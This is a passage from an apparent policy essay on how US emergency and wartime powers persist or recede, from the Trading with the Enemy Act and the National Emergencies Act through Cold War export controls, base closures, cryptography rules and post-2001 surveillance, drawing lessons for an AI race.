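### The act's legal status in late 2026

Congress used to renew the act for five or six years at a time, but since the autumn of 2025 it has passed only short extensions.

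| Step | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Most of the act lapses after September 30, 2025 | None |
| Stopgap law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension shows how little effort a renewal takes. The U.S. Congress changed the expiry date with a single sentence in a bill that kept the whole government funded, between provisions on a food aid program and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The bill passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

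In early December 2026 the act was therefore in force, but most of it would lapse after December 11 unless Congress voted again. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that government funding would run out on the same day and that Congress had not agreed on another extension by the end of November. The House voted to renew the act through 2031 in its annual defense bill, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Breaking Defense, 2026). The House passed the bill by only 216 to 212 (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*), but that margin is weak evidence of how much support the act has, since a House committee had approved a separate five-year renewal by 41 to 0.

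A lapse does not end all of the law's effects. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone advised that they could arguably still place new rated orders under certain existing contracts. One of the four permanent sections also still protected companies from lawsuits for obeying a rated order.

### From enemy trade to the bank closure

The law behind most emergency declarations began in World War I. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let the president control commerce with the enemy, and its section 5(b) covered foreign exchange and gold. Congress kept the act when it ended most other wartime laws in March 1921.

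Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, in the middle of a run on the banks. Two days later he closed every bank in the country, citing section 5(b), although the United States had been at peace for over a decade. The legal basis was weak because Congress had written the clause for wartime and excluded purely domestic credit.

Congress fixed this on March 9 with the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what Roosevelt had already done and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency that a president declared. The House debated the bill for about forty minutes, and most members had not seen a copy.

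Later uses of section 5(b) had less and less to do with bank runs or enemies. In April 1933 Roosevelt used it to make Americans hand over most of their gold. In 1968 Johnson used it to protect the dollar by restricting American companies' investment abroad. He relied on the emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in December 1950.

### Four forgotten emergencies

In the early 1970s the Senate set up a committee to end Truman's emergency. Its original name referred to "the National Emergency", in the singular, but under Senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias it found that four were still in force:

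- Roosevelt's, from the banking crisis of 1933
- Truman's, from the Korean War in 1950
- Nixon's, from a postal strike in March 1970
- Nixon's, from August 1971, when the country was running short of gold and foreign currency

The strike had lasted about a week. The committee reported in November 1973 that some 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Together they allowed him to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. Nobody had kept a complete list, so the committee's staff compiled one.

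Most of these powers went unused, so the number is a better measure of legal authority than of how Americans were governed. But dormant emergencies still mattered because, as Johnson's investment controls show, a president who wanted a new power did not have to persuade anyone that there was a new emergency.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It cut off the powers that depended on the four old emergencies from September 1978, with some exceptions, and set rules for new ones:

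1. The president must declare the emergency publicly and name the laws he intends to use.
2. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue.
3. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.
4. Congress can end it at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed the last of these safeguards in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, when it ruled that Congress could not overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypassed the president. In 1985 Congress therefore changed the procedure for ending an emergency to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president who wants to keep an emergency needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators.

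In 2019, Congress tried to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. The resolution passed the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the votes to override him. Both houses passed another resolution that September, with the same result.

Congress has ended one emergency, which was declared over COVID-19. President Biden opposed the April 2023 resolution but signed it, a month before he had planned to end the emergency.

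The other safeguards have also been weak. For more than forty years Congress mostly ignored its duty to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. In March 2025 the House blocked quick votes on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days.

The annual expiry has the same weakness as the yearly review of secrecy orders, because the president decides whether to renew his own emergency. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes a general problem, which is that constitutions carefully set out how an emergency starts but barely address how it must end. In the United States, Congress did write rules for ending emergencies, but they failed because one depended on the president's restraint and another did not survive in court.

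### The 1977 act and the emergencies now in force

The reform of 1976 left section 5(b) alone. Congress limited it to wartime a year later in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also gave presidents a similar but narrower power for peacetime emergencies. The president can freeze property and block transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A House committee wrote that emergencies are by nature "rare and brief".

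This reform let existing uses of the 1917 act continue. The American embargo on Cuba still relies on that act, and presidents have extended the authority every September.

President Carter declared the first emergency under the new law in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, and at 47 years it is the oldest in force. Later presidents have declared roughly ninety more, and about fifty were in force in early 2026. Nearly all rely on the 1977 act.

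Most of the emergencies in that total freeze the assets of foreign officials, companies or armed groups, and few Americans notice them, so the total exaggerates how far the United States is under emergency rule. Some have ended promptly. President George H. W. Bush lifted the emergency over Nicaragua in March 1990, weeks after voters removed the Sandinista government, and the one over Panama in April, three months after American forces captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Both targeted a specific foreign government, so it was easy to tell when the reason for them had gone. The emergency over Iran, by contrast, has changed purpose several times, from the hostages to terrorism and nuclear weapons.

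The largest new use of the 1977 act came in 2025, when Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. No president had used the act for tariffs before. The government argued that the power to "regulate" imports, wording Congress had carried over from the 1917 act, included the power to tax them.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this use of the 1977 act by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The ruling shows that courts can stop a new use of an emergency power, even one central to a president's program. But the Court left the act in place for sanctions and did not decide whether the emergencies were real. Trump announced a new global tariff the same day under a 1974 trade law. That law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them, a much tighter limit than yearly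 renewal by the president.

### Export controls from 1940 to 2018

American export controls began as preparation for World War II. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress let the president restrict exports of weapons, machine tools and other materials the country might need for its own defense. Roosevelt soon used the law against Japan as well, cutting off aviation fuel and scrap iron.

Congress had put a two-year limit on the power to control exports but kept extending it, at first for the war and then because goods were scarce. By the time the shortages eased, the Soviet Union had become the main reason for controls. The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed controls for reasons of scarcity, foreign policy and national security. Congress set the Act to expire in June 1951, but it lasted for twenty years.

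| Period | Main legal basis for export controls |
|---|---|
| 1940–1949 | The wartime law of July 1940, which Congress repeatedly extended |
| 1949–1969 | The Export Control Act of 1949 |
| 1970–1979 | The Export Administration Act of 1969 |
| 1979–1990 | The Export Administration Act of 1979, with gaps in 1983–1985 |
| 1990–1993 | A declared emergency |
| 1993–1994 | The 1979 act, revived |
| 1994–2000 | A declared emergency |
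| 2000–2001 | The 1979 act, revived again |
| 2001–2018 | A declared emergency |
| Since August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date |

The 1969 and 1979 acts gave more weight to promoting trade, but both still had expiry dates, and from the 1980s Congress often failed to renew the law in time. Exporters wanted fewer controls, while members worried about security wanted more. Each time the law lapsed, the president declared an emergency under the 1977 act and ordered officials to keep applying the same rules. The threat he cited was, in effect, the absence of an export control law. The controls rested on declared emergencies for more than 25 of the 28 years between September 1990 and August 2018.

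Deadlock in Congress and a president's refusal to sign a renewal both contributed to the first long gap. In the autumn of 1990 both houses passed a bill to renew the law, but it also required sanctions over chemical weapons, and President Bush refused to sign it because he thought it restricted him too much. A sunset clause is supposed to let Congress demand changes in return for renewal, but because an emergency was already in place, the president could keep the controls and reject the changes.

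Penalties for export control violations were lower under the emergency law for many years, and the Commerce Department's agents lost some of their own police powers, so the US Marshals Service had to deputize them. Exporters also challenged the government's right to keep license applications confidential. In September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a new export control law, but the House never passed it.

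In August 2018 Congress finally replaced the emergency as the legal basis for export controls with a permanent statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which later administrations have used to restrict sales of advanced AI chips. The defense law that contained it also renewed the Defense Production Act, another old wartime power, for six years. Even so, presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency because a few sanctions in the 1979 act still depended on it.

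The permanent law can be read as the last step in a ratchet, since what began in 1940 as a two-year measure now has no end date. But it also returned export controls to a statute that Congress had debated and that specified what officials may control and why. Seventeen years of yearly renewals had kept the power formally temporary without giving Congress any real say over it.

### Why renewing is easier than ending

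A president renews an emergency with a notice of a few paragraphs. Congress can renew the Defense Production Act in one line of a government funding bill, and a member who objects would have to vote against the whole bill. If the president objects, ending an emergency or repealing a permanent law takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Defense Production Act should be easier to end, because it lapses if Congress fails to act. Yet the 2025 lapse lasted only about six weeks, and it coincided with a government shutdown rather than any decision to give the act up. One reason the act persists is that new uses attract new supporters. After Biden used it for clean energy, some of his opponents introduced bills to stop presidents from denying Title III money to fossil fuel companies, rather than proposing to abolish Title III.

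This pattern fits Higgs's account, but emergency powers don't always survive. In August 1971 Nixon froze wages and prices under a temporary 1970 law. Congress let that law expire in April 1974, after shortages had made the controls unpopular with business and labor. The four discontinued titles of the Defense Production Act had also expired. Freezing foreign bank accounts and issuing priority orders for missile parts affect far fewer people than wage and price controls, and don't provoke the same kind of opposition.

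### The case for standing powers

Defenders of standing powers argue that a government without them would have to improvise in a crisis. The bank closure of 1933 supports their argument. Roosevelt needed to act within days, and the only law he could find was a wartime clause that didn't fit, so he used it. Congress then approved a very broad power in an afternoon. A banking law written calmly in the 1920s might have let him close the banks without giving every later president control over gold and foreign exchange.

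But presidents don't always use the laws available to them. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but its lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome". Truman claimed constitutional authority instead, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

The Gulf War is a more direct test, because the Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991. In January 1991, about a week before the bombing of Iraq began, President Bush told agencies to use other laws, including a section of the old draft law, to put military orders first. The war was short, so this is weak evidence about a longer one. It suggests that the act matters less than its supporters say, but only because the government had other standing powers it could use.

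*Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow 2025) finds that the act has filled gaps in specific emergencies but has had mixed results in strengthening the defense industry over the long run. Schadlow favors using the act better rather than repealing it. Still, that record is a reason to keep the power ready for emergencies and to be more doubtful about using it as ordinary industrial policy.

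The House committee's renewal bill moves partly in this direction. It would let the president issue priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also stop him from using a declared emergency to avoid telling Congress about large loans. The limit on priority orders would exclude some routine uses, but the president can declare a national emergency alone and renew it every year. Unless Congress also changed the National Emergencies Act, he could declare another emergency in order to place such orders.

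## The drawdown after the Cold War

The Cold War is a closer precedent for an AI race than either World War, because it was a long technological rivalry and nobody knew when it would stop. For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union competed over bombers, missiles, satellites and computers. Then communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. All sides recognized this as the end of the threat, but there was no surrender or peace treaty. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in his *Chairman's Foreword* to a 1997 report on government secrecy that "wars used to end with homecoming parades and demobilization," and he thought the Cold War had ended less clearly.

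### How far the American military shrank

The figures in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. Budget authority is the amount Congress allows the military to commit, and dollar amounts are in 2001 prices.

| Measure | Late Cold War | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense outlays as a share of GDP | 6.2% (1986) | 3.0% | −52% |
| Budget authority | $448 billion (1985) | $302 billion | −33% |
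| Procurement of weapons and equipment | $138 billion (1985) | $55 billion | −60% |
| Research and development | $46 billion (1985) | $39 billion | −15% |
| Active-duty personnel | 2.17 million (1987) | 1.38 million | −36% |
| Civilian employees | 1.03 million (1987) | 0.66 million | −36% |
| Navy ships | 569 (1987) | 316 | −44% |

The US armed forces were slightly smaller in 2000 than in 1948, the low point of the drawdown after World War II. Total federal spending fell from 21.85 percent of GDP in 1990 to 18.22 percent in 2000, according to the Mercatus Center's *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s*, and defense accounted for most of the drop.

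The drawdown looks much smaller in dollars. The Congressional Research Service reports that real defense outlays in 2000 were almost equal to the average for peacetime years of the Cold War. They were also nearly three times as high as in 1948, although the military had about the same number of people. This was partly because pay had risen and modern weapons cost far more.

The savings from a smaller military are known as the peace dividend. Mehuron (1999), in *The Peace Dividend*, put it at $2 trillion. The article appeared in *Air Force Magazine*, whose publisher lobbies for the Air Force and had reason to stress the size of the cuts. But the estimate is plausible if savings are measured against the peak, since the yearly gaps between actual budget authority and the 1985 level add up to about $1.5 trillion by 2000.

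However, 1985 was the peak of a build-up. Budget authority averaged about $295 billion a year in the late 1970s, during the Cold War, and exceeded that level in every year of the 1990s except 1998. Compared with the late 1970s, there was no peace dividend in dollars, although the military took a smaller share of a much larger economy. As with the World Wars, the size of the retreat depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise.

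### How the cuts happened

Congress had cut the defense budget by about 10 percent in real terms before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Mehuron attributes this to large federal deficits and to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms eased tensions from 1985. In February 1986 the Reagan administration planned to give the Defense Department $396 billion in fiscal 1991, but the department got about $280 billion.

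In 1989 and 1990, the first Bush administration decided on deeper cuts. The U.S. Army War College's *Strategy, Forces and Budgets* traces how it settled on an active force 25 percent smaller by 1995. President Bush announced the plan on August 2, 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. The United States fought a war over Kuwait the following winter and then continued the reductions. By 1995 the active force was 27 percent smaller than in 1990.

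The drawdown was slow by historical standards. According to the Congressional Budget Office, defense budgets fell by an average of 44 percent a year after World War II, 23 percent after the Korean War and 6 percent after the peak of the Vietnam War. From 1990 to 1995 they fell by about 5 percent a year. In 1945 conscripts and their families had demanded a quick demobilization, but the soldiers of 1990 were volunteers, and many wanted to stay. The strongest public pressure came from towns that wanted to keep their bases.

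The Conversable Economist's *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025) explains that members of Congress would not vote to close a base in their own district, or to close one elsewhere for fear that theirs would be next. Laws of the 1970s required the Pentagon to notify Congress of proposed closures and study their economic, environmental and strategic effects. These rules effectively prevented closures between 1977 and 1988, according to *Military Bases* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Mayer, in *The Limits of Delegation*, adds that Congress used clauses in spending bills to protect particular bases.

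In 1988 Congress let a special commission choose the bases, and in 1990 it set up an independent one with this procedure:

1. The Defense Department publishes its criteria and proposes a list of closures, based on data that officials certify as accurate.
2. A commission, which the president appoints after consulting congressional leaders, reviews the list and can change it.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list.
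4. The closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days.

A member could therefore vote against the list, tell voters so, and let the closures happen anyway. The president could also veto a rejection, which opponents could override only with two-thirds of both houses. Congress needs the same majority to end a declared national emergency over a president's veto, but here the requirement helped to shrink the military.

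Congress never rejected a closure list, and the four rounds between 1988 and 1995 produced decisions to close 97 of 495 major domestic bases and eliminate about 107,000 civilian jobs. The Defense Department expected to spend $23 billion on the closures by 2001 and eventually save $5.6 billion a year, though GAO found that officials had documented the savings poorly. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025), which argues for more closures, puts the savings from all rounds so far at $13.8 billion a year.

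A sunset clause, which requires Congress to act again to keep a law in force, can end cutbacks as easily as emergency powers. The base-closure procedure had such a clause and expired at the end of 1995, so the old laws that had blocked closures applied again. By then members of Congress distrusted the process, because the Clinton administration had tried to preserve jobs at two Air Force depots, in Texas and California, that the commission had voted to close. In 1997 the secretary of defense asked for two more rounds of closures. Congress eventually allowed one, in 2005.

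Britain began its own reductions in July 1990, when the defense secretary, Tom King, presented a review, *Options for Change*, with plans to cut the regular forces by about 18 percent and halve the British forces in Germany. Further cuts followed in later reviews. The regular forces shrank from about 306,000 people in 1990 to about 208,000 in 2000, and defense spending fell from about 4 percent of GDP to about 2.5 percent. Ministers needed no equivalent of the American commission, because a British government can close bases without a vote in Parliament.

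### The agencies, the alliance and the arsenal

The main security institutions that Congress created in 1947 all survived. Moynihan introduced bills in 1991 and 1995 to abolish the CIA and give its work to the State Department, but neither passed. The CIA instead put more effort into terrorism, drug trafficking and the spread of weapons, as the ratchet thesis would predict.

Intelligence spending rose by 120 percent in the early 1980s, while defense spending rose by 40 percent. Moynihan wrote in 1997 that both had since declined but that intelligence spending was still "well above Cold War levels". The chart he cited began in 1980, so he must have meant the 1980 level rather than the later peak. The public could not check this until 1997, when the government first disclosed its total intelligence budget. It was $26.6 billion, as Fulford notes in *The Culture of secrecy*.

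NATO, the American-led alliance, continued after its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991, and in 1999 it admitted three former Pact members. An alliance is not an emergency power, but it gives governments a continuing reason to keep troops and bases abroad. The new members had asked to join, so Washington's reluctance to give up an institution only partly explains why NATO continued and expanded.

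The American nuclear stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 10,600 in 2000 and about 3,700 in 2023. The legal arrangements governing it changed much less. The president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The Energy Department's defense budget grew by 12 percent in real terms between 1985 and 2000, although part of the money went to cleaning up contaminated weapons sites.

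### The Moynihan commission on secrecy

In 1994 Congress created a commission to examine the classification system. Moynihan chaired it, and it reported in March 1997. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know.

The commission found that, apart from nuclear information, the classification system had almost no basis in statute. Presidents had run it by executive order for nearly fifty years. In practice, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". About two million officials and one million employees of private contractors could classify documents, most of them by carrying over a marking from an earlier document. In 1995 they made about 3.6 million classification decisions, nearly 400,000 of them at the top secret level. The government also held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified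 records over 25 years old.

Some of this secrecy protected nothing. Senator John Kerry, who had helped review thousands of classified documents about missing American soldiers, estimated that no more than a couple of hundred pages still needed protection. In the better-known Venona project, Americans decoded Soviet spies' messages in the 1940s. An American cipher clerk told Moscow about the project in 1948, yet the government did not release the messages until 1995. For most of that time, it kept them from American historians and a public that was arguing bitterly about whether the spies had existed.

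Moynihan argued in a 1998 book that the secrecy system showed no sign of receding. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, disagreed, and there was evidence for the reviewer's view. President Clinton had ordered agencies in 1995 to release most old records. The same magazine's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reported that agencies were declassifying documents faster than ever before and that new classification decisions had dropped to a record low of about three million a year. It also reported that many agencies were openly defying Clinton's order.

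The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Secrecy would end after ten years unless an agency certified that it was still necessary, and after thirty years unless release would cause demonstrable harm. Members of the commission introduced a bipartisan bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress did not pass it. Two decades later, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations "never happened", in testimony that Unredacted published. President Obama did carry out one of them in 2009, when he created a national declassification center by executive order.

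Officials therefore classified somewhat less in the 1990s, but their power to classify did not change. The commission had warned that the system "will perpetuate itself absent outside intervention". After September 2001, the government was still withholding fifty-year-old intelligence budget figures, as Aftergood complained in *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*.

### The end of CoCom

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and later China. By the end it had 17 members and a staff of about 20, and it met in an annex of the American embassy in Paris. It operated without a treaty. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's sale of a listed item. Grimmett (2006) notes in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons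 Export Controls* that it was usually the United States that used the veto.

In November 1993 CoCom's members agreed to dissolve it, and it closed on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not begin until July 1996, and some people called the period in between "NoCom".

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed CoCom's purpose. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) examines why its members didn't give it a new one, as NATO's members did with their alliance. Lipson finds that European governments worried about losing sales and resented American dominance of the committee, while the United States had come to think that the embargo was slowing Russia's move to a market economy. Members had more reason to close CoCom, which cost them business, than NATO, which offered them protection.

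The members still wanted some controls. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's weapons programs had advanced, which gave governments a new reason to coordinate. But the new arrangement was much weaker. Its 33 founding members included Russia, and each member decides for itself what to export. If one government refuses a sale, another may make it and needs only to tell the rest. In 1999 the United States proposed banning this practice, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the proposal.

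CoCom closed because the threat had gone, but governments kept their own authority over exports. The American president continued to control exports under declared emergencies, and many items on CoCom's lists moved to other bodies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the nuclear list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and that a narrower list replaced the industrial one.

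### Cryptography

Cryptography, the encoding of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, was almost entirely military until the 1970s, when academic researchers began publishing powerful new methods. According to *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, the government tried and failed to get the kind of "born secret" control over cryptography that it had over nuclear information. Diffie was one of the researchers who published the new methods, and both he and Landau opposed the government's policy.

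Officials turned to export controls instead. They treated cryptography as a munition, so a company needed a license for each foreign customer. The controls also weakened the security of software sold at home, because American software companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to produce two versions of each product. The government could therefore limit what Americans used without asking Congress for a law.

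The rules depended mainly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every value of a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work.

| Date | American export rule |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products allowed for two years if the company promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key |
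| 1998 | 56-bit products allowed without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products allowed with keys of any length, after a government review |
| October 2000 | Simpler rules for exports to 23 countries, including the European Union |

The government kept its export controls on cryptography for most of the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how officials changed their justification from military intelligence to catching terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. This is the spread to new uses that Gross warned about. But proposals that suited the police were less useful to the intelligence agencies, which became less vocal in their support.

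The spread of the internet did the most to defeat the export controls on encryption. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it if American ones could not. Programmers also began sharing source code freely, so people abroad could add encryption to American programs exported without it. The military itself wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into products they could not export.

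Lawsuits added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that requiring a license to publish encryption code online violated his freedom of speech. He won in a federal district court and again on appeal in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government had good reason to fear a defeat in the Supreme Court, but it loosened its rules before the rehearing, without a court forcing it to. In 2003 a judge ruled against Bernstein because he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case (Brausch 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

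By 1999 five House committees had approved versions of a bill to free cryptography exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. That September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would relax the rules itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this avoided the loss of control a new law would have brought. Officials kept the authority to regulate cryptography, and they still reviewed new products and set tighter limits on sales to foreign governments.

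CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, but export controls on cryptography outlasted the Soviet Union by more than eight years. The end of the Cold War made those controls easier to relax, but that happened only because a large industry stood to lose customers to foreign suppliers.

### The peace dividend after 2001

Defense spending rose from 3 percent of GDP in 2000 to 4.8 percent in 2009, the same share as in 1992, according to The Washington Times (2009). Most of this increase followed the attacks of September 11 and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The number of active-duty troops hardly changed, and by 2024 the share had fallen back to about 3 percent. The increase looks more like a response to new wars than a return of the Cold War military.

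But the reductions had ended before the attacks. Budget authority rose by 5.6 percent in real terms in fiscal 1999, when the United States had no rival of comparable strength, and the administration planned to hold it steady until 2005. A supporter of the ratchet thesis could reasonably treat this level as the higher path Higgs describes.

The peace dividend is good evidence that a democracy can reduce its military after a long rivalry, even when many politicians want to keep their local bases. It is weaker evidence about power over citizens, because the United States had already given up much of that power by 1989. The draft had ended in 1973 and general price controls in 1974. The emergency powers that remained, such as classification, mostly cost little money, so cutting the budget barely affected them.

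The agencies and secrecy rules of the Cold War were all still in place on September 11, 2001, but the old cryptography controls were not. A few weeks after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new limits on encryption. Neither the administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he soon dropped the idea. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had already accepted in 2000 that it would not be able to read some messages, and strong encryption was by then on sale around the world.

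## American surveillance after September 11

The government expanded surveillance after September 11, though it did not bring back the old cryptography controls. President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone and internet communications without court orders. Three weeks later, 45 days after the attacks, he signed the Patriot Act.

The Patriot Act loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), and the secret program bypassed it. Congress passed FISA during the Cold War, after learning that intelligence agencies had spied on antiwar protesters and civil rights leaders. The law required the agencies to get an order from a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

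### The Patriot Act

The act passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Some members supported it only because sixteen of its surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent, including rules that let criminal investigators share wiretap results with intelligence officers. It kept an end date for the other two and for a related power it had added in 2004:

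- Roving wiretaps let agents follow a target who keeps changing phones without asking the court for a new order each time.
- Section 215 let the FBI get a court order for business records or any other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation.
- The "lone wolf" rule allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect who had no known link to a group or government.

Gross had doubted that the sunset clauses would make much difference, and he was right about the fourteen provisions that became permanent. But the deadline gave Congress a chance to add safeguards. The 2006 law required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of Section 215 and of national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand records without a judge's approval. The first audits, published in 2007, found that the FBI had widely misused the letters.

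Other parts of the act never had an end date. One let agents search a home or office and tell the owner later. Of the 11,129 requests investigators made for these delayed-notice warrants or extensions in fiscal 2013, 51 involved terrorism and most involved drugs. The Justice Department had presented the power as a tool against terrorists, although the text covered any federal crime from the start.

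Congress renewed the three temporary powers several times before they lapsed on March 15, 2020. Both houses passed versions of another renewal that spring, but House leaders dropped the bill after President Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before they lapsed. For new cases, Section 215 reverted to a much narrower rule from 1998 that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

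It is harder to tell whether all the surveillance stopped. During the debate, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that the president could conduct the same surveillance without permission from Congress. In June 2020 two senators asked whether the government was relying on secret claims of inherent presidential power. They had received no answer by September, according to Common Dreams (2020).

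### Bulk phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Bush's secret order of October 2001. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. In May 2006 the surveillance court agreed to put the program under Section 215. That section required records to be "relevant" to an investigation, and the government argued that a whole database was relevant because records of terrorists' calls were somewhere in it.

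Analysts could search the database only for phone numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism, but they could follow the connections three steps out. If each person had 75 contacts and no two people shared any, one search would reach 75 people at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third.

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the program was still secret. Members could read classified descriptions of it, but voters could not know what their representatives were renewing. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

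An independent federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case in which the bulk collection program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The section was due to expire at the end of that month, so opponents of bulk collection did not need to win a repeal. Congress let the section lapse for a day, then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November.

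Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get records within two steps of a suspect. The NSA still collected 534 million records in 2017 from only 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the program because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It shut the program down in early 2019. According to the privacy board, the program had cost $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

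In August 2019 the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the authority for the discontinued phone records program permanent, in case it became useful again. Congress did not, and the authority lapsed in March 2020. The program is one of the clearest cases of a post-2001 power receding, although ending it took a leak, a court defeat and poor results as well as a sunset clause. Without the leak, Congress would probably have renewed Section 215 in 2015 as it had before.

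### From a secret program to Section 702

Bush's order of 2001 also let the NSA intercept international calls and emails without a warrant when one party had suspected links to al-Qaeda. *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005. Congress let the interception continue and gave it a legal basis, first in a temporary law of August 2007 and then in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008.

Section 702 of FISA, which the 2008 act created, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies without a court order for each target. It was never limited to terrorism, and agencies can target any foreigner abroad whose messages may contain foreign intelligence. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collected messages for an American's name or email address.

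Congress always gave Section 702 an end date, but kept moving it.

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | December 31, 2012 |
| Renewal, December 2012 | December 31, 2017 |
| Stopgap, December 2017 | January 19, 2018 |
| Renewal, January 2018 | December 31, 2023 |
| Stopgap, December 2023 | April 19, 2024 |
| Renewal, April 2024 | April 20, 2026 |
| Two stopgaps, spring 2026 | April 30, then June 12, 2026 |

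The number of targets the government reported under FISA Section 702 grew from 89,138 in 2013 to an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

By contrast, the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell sharply after 2022. Court opinions released in 2023 revealed that agents had improperly searched for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law. Searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, still about 94 percent below the 2022 total.

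The 2024 law also expanded Section 702 to more kinds of companies, allowed searches to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, and added international drug trafficking to the purposes of collection. In the same debate, the House rejected a warrant requirement for searches about Americans by a vote of 212 to 212.

### Why Congress let Section 702 lapse

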